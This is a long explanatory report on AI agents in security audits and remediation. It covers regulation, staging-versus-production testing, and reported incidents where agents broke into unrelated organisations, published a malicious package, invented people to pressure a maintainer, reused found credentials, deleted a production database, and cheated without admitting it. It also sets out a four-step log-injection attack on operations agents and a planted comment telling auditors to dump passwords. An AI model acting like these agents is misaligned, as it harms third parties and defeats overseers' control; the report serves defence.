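A member of the research team watched every agent session and could stop it by ending the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Meanwhile, a member of the IT department watched the network's logs. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe activity from any participant, but the study included only a few long agent runs, so rare accidents might not have shown up.

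The safeguards made the test safer but less realistic. The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows what the agents could find on a real network, but not whether they could have found the same things while defenders were trying to stop them.

Neither study tried the bounded live test described earlier. AISI's researcher approved every action, but in a staging environment. The Stanford team worked on production and generally watched the agents instead of approving each step. How well step-by-step approval protects production from an AI agent is therefore still a matter of judgement.

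### What the rules ask for

Official advice differs on where to test. New Zealand's NCSC prefers to keep the AI in a testing or development environment. It also wants organisations to have a process for filtering out false positives, and to have people with security experience, or knowledge of the systems, guide and validate the work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre points out that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them, which is a practical reason to have such a process.

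The European Union requires some tests to take place in production. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), selected financial firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate likely attackers, at least every three years unless the regulator changes the interval. The test must run on "live production systems" that support critical or important functions. Firms must also test all the systems behind those functions every year, but these tests do not have to run in production and can use milder methods such as vulnerability scans and source-code reviews.

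The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. It distinguishes threat-led tests, which cover a whole organisation, including its people and procedures, from conventional penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation. Threat-led tests are kept secret because security staff who knew about one would be more alert than usual. A staging copy can reproduce a firm's software and alarms, as AISI's did, but not how its security team behaves on an ordinary working day.

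The Commission acknowledges that testing can crash systems and cause data to be lost, modified or disclosed. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, assesses the risks beforehand and reviews the possible impact throughout. Testers must not make uncontrolled changes or deliberately interrupt critical functions. They must use kill switches tied to the test's scope and dates. Afterwards, they must remove any malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they captured.

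These rules are written for human testers. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, insurance, and references from earlier work. A firm can depart from such requirements in exceptional circumstances if it reduces the resulting risks. An AI agent would therefore normally be a tool used by a qualified team rather than the tester.

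New Zealand's guidance and the European rules conflict less than they seem to. The guidance is mainly for organisations that want AI to scan their own code, while DORA's live tests are occasional exercises by experienced people at firms whose failure could harm the financial system. A bank could keep its agents in a test environment all year and still hire people to attack production. The two would conflict if the bank wanted those people to use an agent.

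*CIP-010-5*, a version of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) power grid standard on configuration changes and vulnerability assessments, requires a "paper or active" assessment of high-impact and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months. A separate implementation plan sets its effective date. A paper assessment is presumably a review of documents and settings, so a read-only agent could do much of it.

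For high-impact systems, the standard also requires an active assessment at least every 36 months, as far as the system allows. Operators can do this in a test environment that minimises the differences from production, or in production in a way that minimises adverse effects. The choice makes sense for equipment that may fail when scanned. An operator that chooses the test environment must document how it differs from production and how the assessment accounted for the differences.

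### How a staging copy misleads

Differences between staging and production can make production look either weaker or stronger than it is. If a company pays for an advanced firewall only in production, or gives its engineers wider permissions in staging so that they can work faster, an attack may succeed in staging but fail in production. If production still includes an old server that nobody thought to copy, a test in staging will miss any weakness in that server that an attacker could find.

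Staging can also differ from production in its data and traffic. A badly written query that runs instantly on a staging database with 100 fake customers might tie up a production database with ten million real ones. In staging, a payment provider's system may be replaced by a simple stand-in that accepts every request. AISI was in a better position than many companies because it defines its infrastructure in code and can deploy the same definition twice. It says its findings applied equally to production.

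A less faithful copy of production is still useful, because it only has to match production in the respects that the attack depends on. If the team writes these down after a successful attack in staging, the read-only agent can check each one in production. For the path to the customer database, the list might include the version of the web server's software, the role's permission to read the store, the presence of the credential and the firewall rule between the server and the database. If all of them hold in production, the attack will probably work there too. It could still fail if it also depended on something that nobody noticed, such as the absence of a security product that production has.

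Drawing a conclusion about production is harder when an attack fails in staging. The finding should stay open until the team has found out what stopped the attack and confirmed that the same obstacle exists in production.

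## Whether agents keep to the scope they are given

If a company asks its agent to examine the billing servers through an account that can also read the payroll servers, it is relying on the agent to follow the instruction and keep to the billing servers. In 2026, AISI and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI reported cases in which agents went far beyond their instructions. Some of those agents broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

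The testers had told these agents to attack something, usually with safety filters switched off, and several testers had set up the test environment wrongly. None of the agents was examining its operator's own production systems through a read-only account. How often they misbehaved therefore doesn't predict how often such an agent would exceed its scope. But these cases are the best available evidence of what a capable agent does when a limit is stated but not technically enforced.

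### AISI's runs on the open internet

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring how well models can attack. It did 122 runs across seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven, the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, and had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It hadn't told the agents what else they could or couldn't do online.

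AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). Almost all came from one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares are rough because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In one of its two actions, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A clean record in 44 runs is also weak evidence, since the true rate could still be up to about 7%.

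In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July. It came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

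AISI thinks the agents strayed outside their scope mainly because they were persistently pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents strayed even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI now requires a justification for internet access. It is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

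A week before the alert, AISI published a study of cheating, which it defines to include out-of-scope actions taken as a shortcut to the goal. Every model it tested for this behaviour attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. This is another reason to rely on the platform's logs rather than the agent's account.

### The same behaviour in simulation

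AISI then built a simulation in which agents could attempt supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the target will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, again with cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. These figures count only completed attacks, so they aren't comparable with the July figure, which counts any unsanctioned action.

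AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the agents to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A stock reply could easily cause the same mistake at a company that leaves an agent running overnight. An unanswered request should count as a refusal, and the software that runs the agent should enforce that.

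OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model is stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to lose data, take excessive access or circumvent controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out the less favourable findings of outside evaluators, although the system card included them. Both sets of results may be right, since the first concerns mostly ordinary work and the second an agent that testers had told to attack. An agent auditing a production system falls between these cases, because it has to look for ways to attack the system without carrying them out.

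AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs that it is in a simulation. If it holds back less when it thinks nobody can be hurt, the rate on real systems would be lower than 29.2%, but given the July runs, we can't assume it would be zero.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

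| Model | What preceded the intrusion | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It found early on that it could reach the internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security vendor's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | It lost access |
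| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into systems of unrelated organisations | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Opus 4.6 | It accidentally broke its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

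OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, a company that tests its models. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, so the model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards.

Other agents escaped their environment or broke into someone else's system. Lbath and colleagues record that the OpenAI agents that escaped through an unknown flaw in July went on to attack several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read files that weren't public.

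Anthropic has since added monitors that can block actions as they happen, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI is reviewing how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, credentials and stopping conditions. In a discussion of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse by attackers.

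### When the agent misunderstands its scope

When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name.

Anthropic tested this explanation by resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point after editing what it has read. The percentages are the share of re-runs in which the model acted on the real site:

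| Text added | Only read from the site | Wrote to it, scanned it or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clear statements about authorisation made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none. The remedy for this kind of violation therefore takes fairly little effort. The operator names the systems in scope, says who authorised the work, excludes everything else, and tells the agent that being able to reach a system doesn't mean it has permission.

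After the notice, about nine in ten of the remaining violations were reads. If the site had belonged to the agent's own company, a read-only account would have prevented many of the more aggressive actions, but not these reads.

### When the agent pursues the task past its scope

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. Anthropic first described the incidents it disclosed in July as closer to operational failures, because the model kept writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic now says it relied too much on those statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the run on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

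Re-runs tested how Mythos 5 responded to stronger evidence that the target was real, given just before it committed to uploading the package. The share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

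A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model had read. The figure fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. These re-runs started near harmful actions, when the model was already off course, so a reminder might work for longer with an agent that hasn't strayed. But the incident runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and by then a sentence at the top of the prompt would be far back in the context. The software that runs the agent could repeat the scope before every tool call.

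Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and in every re-run the model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up as soon as it had broken its target, and seven more times after that, but the command was faulty. In an audit, "no path to the customer database found" should count as a good result, or the agent will be under pressure to look for one outside its scope. The internal model's decision to stop after recognising a real company was mostly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs from that moment.

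A second program that judges each action is a useful backstop, but it can also fail. Anthropic's classifier for blocking dangerous actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But reasoning can also help a monitor. With the internal model, the same monitor caught the incident only where the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases.

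### When the boundary isn't there

Anthropic and Irregular both mistakenly thought they had cut their test environments off from the internet, and they told the models so. This made things worse because it gave the models a reason to treat every real system they met as part of the exercise. Operators should test a boundary before describing it to an agent as fact.

The remedy is to try the forbidden connections from inside the agent's environment before each run, and to set an alarm for traffic that should be impossible. Even experienced testers need this check. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in a later AISI exercise, a configuration mistake gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended. The mistake affected the measurement but did not affect anyone outside the exercise, because AISI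 had switched the internet off.

One incident can have more than one of these causes. In AISI's July runs, the agents went beyond their scope in pursuing a hard task, the instructions on internet use were incomplete, and there was no technical barrier around the range.

### Whether newer models stray less

Anthropic has since tested eight of its models in two simulated scenarios. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise that couldn't be solved within the scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second had tasks in software engineering, data work and server administration that an agent couldn't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

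| Model | Severe action in the attack exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 improved on Mythos 5 in both columns, as Anthropic emphasises, but it did worse than Opus 4.6 in the attack exercise. The improvement there mainly reflects Mythos 5's unusually bad result. The results for ordinary technical work, in the second column, are more encouraging, and that work is also closer to what a defensive agent does. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these scenarios, which probably inflates the rates.

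Some evidence suggests that training affects whether agents keep to their scope. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is marked to get a good score. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the seven other production models never did. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. However, Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, and AISI's results for OpenAI's models got worse with each newer model. A company can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent keep to its scope more reliably, so it should repeat its own tests after each upgrade.

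### An agent inside its own company

In Anthropic's simulated attack exercise, the models took severe actions only when they had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. An agent auditing production has less reason to think its situation is fake, and its operator can truthfully tell it that the systems are real.

Opus 4.7 treated a system as authorised because it could reach the system and the name matched. This mistake would be easier to make in an audit than in an exercise, because nearly every server inside a company meets both conditions. An agent examining the billing servers could use the same reasoning to conclude that it was authorised to examine the payroll servers.

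In at least five of these cases (three of Anthropic's four incidents, the Irregular incident and Sol's run at AISI), agents also used credentials they had come across. A company should therefore expect that its agent may use any working password it can read, which makes it more important to keep stored passwords out of the agent's reach.

The company can remove the payroll servers from the account's permissions so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement about payroll. If it wants to keep the servers readable because an attack path might run through them, it can at least have the platform raise an alert whenever the agent reads from them during a billing task.

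## What goes wrong when one agent both finds and fixes

If an agent with a read-only account strays from the billing servers to the payroll servers, it can read what's there but can't change it. If the agent also has to fix what it finds, its account needs permission to make changes, and the same mistake can alter payroll settings. Other mistakes also become more harmful, because the agent can act on its conclusions without anyone else seeing them first.

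Companies combine the two jobs mainly to get fixes out faster. The accidents described here involve coding and operations agents, which write software and keep it running, not agents that search for vulnerabilities. The accidents are still relevant because a coding agent that repairs a fault also examines a system, decides what is wrong and changes it.

### A wrong diagnosis becomes a change

Suppose an agent finds that a storage area is open to everyone, sees no recent access in the logs, and concludes that nobody uses it. A read-only agent would recommend deleting it, and an engineer who knows that the accountants use it once a quarter would reject the recommendation. An agent with write access could delete it immediately, and the company might not notice until the end of the quarter.

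Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes an accident of this sort from April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but its access token had broad permissions across environments, and the volume held the production database.

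The deletion took nine seconds and a single request. It also destroyed the recent backups, which were on the same volume. PocketOS still had a backup from three months earlier, and its staff tried to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed, without reading Railway's documentation or checking whether the two environments shared the volume. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but these omissions fit what happened. Crane put more of the blame on Railway, because its system deleted a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. He also said Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents in this way. Jacobs points out that PocketOS had let the agent work on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a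 test environment. The article relies on Crane's account and includes no reply from Railway or Cursor, so it isn't enough to decide how to divide the blame.

The agent's guess would not have harmed customers if its token had been unable to delete production volumes, whoever was at fault. The agent could still have had the right to change staging, so the case supports narrow permissions in general at least as much as it supports separating finding from fixing.

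A similar dispute concerns Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their spending. In December 2025 it was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Engineers had asked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug in the service, according to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, which draws on the Financial Times. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's central claim, that Kiro decided by itself to "delete and re-create the environment". The Financial Times got this claim from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

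Amazon rejects that account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they make mistakes more common. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, says Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it pushes changes, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

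Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about blame than about permissions. If Amazon is right, the misconfigured role made the outage possible, which is an even more direct argument for restricting what an agent's account can do. The outage doesn't show that an agent is more dangerous than an engineer with the same role, because that would require comparing how often each makes such mistakes over many changes.

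### How much a reviewer helps

An example with invented numbers shows how checking each change first can reduce accidents. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a year and chooses a destructive change in 0.2% of them. If it can act alone, the company should expect two accidents a year, with an 86% chance of at least one. If a reviewer checks every change and misses one destructive change in ten, the expected number falls to one every five years, and the chance of at least one in a given year falls to 18%.

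This assumes that the reviewer's errors have nothing to do with the agent's. In practice the same misleading log entry or the same gap in the documentation could fool both. The expected number of accidents is then:

```
N × p × (s + (1 − s) × m)
```

N is the number of runs and p is the chance that a run ends in a destructive choice. The share of these mistakes that the reviewer would also make, and so never catch, is s. The reviewer's chance of missing any of the others is m. With N = 1,000, p = 0.002 and m = 0.1:

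| Share of mistakes the reviewer would also make | Expected accidents a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 48% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 67% |
| 75% | 1.55 | 79% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 86% |

If the reviewer shares only a quarter of the agent's mistakes, the company has more than three times as many accidents as it would with an independent reviewer. If the reviewer shares half, making it more careful helps little, because even if it caught every mistake it didn't share, it would let through one accident a year.

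A company can easily overlook this when it tests a reviewer. If engineers plant obvious errors in proposed changes and the reviewer catches 90% of them, the engineers have measured m but learned almost nothing about s. A better test would use mistakes the agent has actually made.

If the agent is read-only, somebody or something else has to make the change and can check it first, but there is no guarantee that they will check it well. If an engineer applies every recommendation without reading it, the expected number of accidents is still two a year.

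### The agent judges its own fix

A fix and its check are most likely to share a mistake when the same agent does both. Suppose an agent finds a publicly accessible storage area containing a company's invoices and removes the rule that lets everyone in. It then rereads the settings, sees that the rule is gone, and closes the finding. But some older invoices have their own permissions, which still make them public. The agent didn't know about those permissions when it wrote the fix, so it doesn't look for them when checking it. This may leave the company worse off than an open finding would, because nobody is now looking for the problem.

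Lbath and colleagues treat checking a patch as a separate task from writing one. To check patches well, a system must accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones, even those that pass the tests. A fix can stop the demonstration attack and still leave the underlying flaw. People make this mistake too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

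It is much less clear how often a model approves its own wrong fix. Lbath and colleagues found that remediation is the least measured part of the work they reviewed. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, models rejected real flaws when reviewing their own reports. This shows that self-review is unreliable, but not how often it accepts a bad fix.

An agent with write access could also change the test instead of fixing the system. Cloudflare saw models edit source code until their attacks worked, and an agent under pressure to close findings might instead weaken a check until it passes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

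A company can keep the original demonstration of the flaw where the fixing agent can't edit it, and have a separate program rerun it after the fix. For the invoices, that program would try to fetch several old and new files from outside without logging in. This still misses any flaw the demonstration doesn't cover, so for an important fix, a person or a different model should also check for other routes to the same data.

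### Hostile text reaches an agent that can act

Attackers can deliberately cause a wrong diagnosis. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested this on agents for AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents read a system's telemetry (its logs, performance measurements and records of requests), diagnose the problem, and recommend or carry out a repair. In the tests, the attacker had access only to the public website and didn't know which agent the company used.

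The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker looks up which software the site runs, and writes a short text that blames a plausible fault and proposes a harmful repair, such as installing a web server from a source that the attacker controls.
2. A program sends the site faulty requests with this text in many of the fields, for example as the name of a user who doesn't exist. The site records the errors in its logs, including the text.
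3. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs, mistakes the text for a genuine explanation, and recommends or carries out the repair.

In one demonstration on a simulated social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 records. The agent checked several performance measurements, reached the logs at its fifth step, and adopted the attacker's explanation, adding the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. Details like this make a false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer because the agent got them by inspecting the system.

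Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, covering three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, the more capable model. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better still. The success rate was also lower, at 82%, in a hotel booking system where the attacker's text reached only records of web addresses, whose encoding garbled it.

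Another model judged whether each trial had succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. A trial counted as a success if the agent recommended the attacker's repair, even if it didn't carry it out, so the 90% is a rate of harmful advice. The rate of harmful changes could be nearly as high if the agent can act on its own conclusions. If somebody has to approve the repair, that rate also depends on how often that person is fooled.

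Conventional prompt injections, which instruct a model to drop its task and do something else, did much worse. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten in the setting that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in about half the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. The successful text instead suggested an easy answer to the problem the agent was already trying to solve, without instructing it to change tasks. This also helped the text get past three detectors built to catch prompt injections, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

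These agents were repairing faults, not looking for vulnerabilities, but the two jobs use much of the same material. Running a security agent every night, rather than in response to alerts, offers little protection, since Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with agents that inspected the system on a schedule.

### Defences against hostile text

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. During setup, a program sends a harmless marker word through every input it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker and makes a template for each type of record that contains it. When the agent later asks for a log entry, the defence replaces the text in the places where the marker appeared with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many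 errors.

With AIOpsShield in place, every attack failed, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. But this test repeated the original attacks and didn't let an attacker look for a way around the defence. AIOpsShield can fail if the setup misses an input or if a record has no regular structure, and it doesn't protect against a malicious tool. It would also hide more useful information from a vulnerability-finding agent than from an operations agent. An outsider's text can be evidence of an attack, and replacing all the comments in source code with labels would hide much of what the agent is supposed to read.

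Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, assume that some hostile text will get through, and limit what the agent can do in response. Their agent reviews security alerts but can't write commands. It has to choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process, deleting a file or disabling a user. Another program checks the target and writes the command from a template. This would have prevented the agent from installing software from an attacker's source, unless somebody had prepared a script for doing so. An attacker can still influence which action the agent chooses and against whom, and might, for instance, try to get it to disable the account of the engineer investigating the attack.

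Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model. On 200 hostile inputs, the filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median response time rose from 0.3 seconds to about 14, so they recommend using the system with human approval or a delay. Having a small model screen the inputs first made the system fast again but cut detection to 58.0%.

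The 94.5% figure probably overstates the protection against the attack on AIOps agents. Most of the inputs were requests that models should refuse, taken from public collections and placed inside realistic log entries. They look more like the conventional injections that failed in Pasquini and colleagues' tests than the false explanations that succeeded.

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automatically generating prompt injection attacks, describes a growing view that companies can contain these attacks but are unlikely ever to eliminate them. If so, a company has to plan for its agent acting on an attacker's text, and what the agent can do then depends on its permissions.

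### Erased evidence and stolen credentials

An agent with write access can also destroy the record of what happened. In the six agencies' scenario, the patching agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group and couldn't delete the logs directly, so the agent uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it, much as Tymshare's compiler did. The scenario is hypothetical, but every step uses access the company granted on purpose.

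OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised, so the company must also check on whose behalf the agent is acting. Making the agent read-only would protect the logs, but the agent could then no longer install patches. It would be better to let it write only where updates go.

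If the agent also looks for weaknesses, an attacker no longer needs an insider, because the agent's job includes reading text from outsiders. An attacker could use a false log entry to persuade it to make a harmful change and then delete old entries "to free up space", including the false one. Investigators would find a change by a trusted agent and no sign of what caused it. The agent's permissions could allow each of these actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the general point that agents can do harm by combining authorised actions that are each harmless alone.

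Losing the logs also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits fault diagnosis into four stages and logs each one. When a diagnosis is wrong, an operator can find the stage that failed, correct it and run the rest again. This works only if the agent can't rewrite the logs of its own reasoning.

The effect of a stolen credential also depends on what the agent may change. A thief with a read-only agent's key can copy settings and may find passwords it can read, which is already serious. If the key belongs to an agent that also makes fixes, the thief can also open the storage area to the public, alter records or create a new account. An expiry time then helps much less, because an hour is long enough to create an account that lasts for months.

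An attacker who misuses an agent's access may also be hard to notice. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look legitimate because the agent normally does these things. An attempt by a read-only agent to change a setting is much easier to spot, since any such attempt is abnormal.

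### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns part of this reasoning into a rule that designers can apply. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The limit is meant to break the chain in which hostile text enters, reaches something sensitive and then causes harm.

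Meta's examples don't include a vulnerability scanner, but the rule applies to one fairly easily:

| Design | A | B | C | Can it work unsupervised under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader that can write only to an internal ticket queue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reader that can also contact any website | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that finds and fixes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate fixer that receives only checked findings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

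The second reader fails even though it has no write access, because sending data out counts under C. A company that makes its agent read-only but leaves it connected to the internet has therefore not satisfied the rule.

Using a separate agent to fix vulnerabilities is safe only if the findings it receives are checked well. A finding can contain an attacker's text or a repair the attacker suggested, so a fixer that receives it is still processing untrusted input. The company could have the agent that finds vulnerabilities fill in a form that names the system, the faulty setting and one of a few permitted changes. The fixer would see only the form, and the finder's explanation would go to a person.

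A combined agent could also satisfy the rule by giving up A. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. A company could similarly let one agent check and correct settings files that only its own engineers can edit. Combining the jobs is sensible there, although an attacker who took over an engineer's account could still plant text in the files. This approach wouldn't work for an agent that reads web server logs.

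Switching an agent's permissions during a session is riskier. Meta allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another in the same session if the switch interrupts the sequence of steps an attacker needs. Gaining write access after reading outsiders' text doesn't interrupt it, so the fixing stage should start in a new session and receive only the checked form.

The rule leaves out much of the problem. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The PocketOS deletion, by Crane's account, involved no hostile text, so an agent with only B and C could have done the same thing. Meta also warns that a supervised design can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

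*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a more controlled way to let agents change infrastructure. The system combines identity checks, limited permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended with either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. A design like this should prevent an agent from improvising when it meets an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did, but it can't guarantee that a verified deployment was the right change to make.

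### A reader that an attacker has misled

Removing write access would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the database, and it stops an agent from erasing logs. It protects less against hostile text, which an attacker can still use to try to make a read-only agent leak information, overlook a flaw or recommend a harmful fix.

An agent can leak passwords without an open internet connection. A settings file might contain a comment with instructions for auditors to include the full contents of the settings store "for completeness". If the agent complies, the passwords end up in a ticket that much of the company can open.

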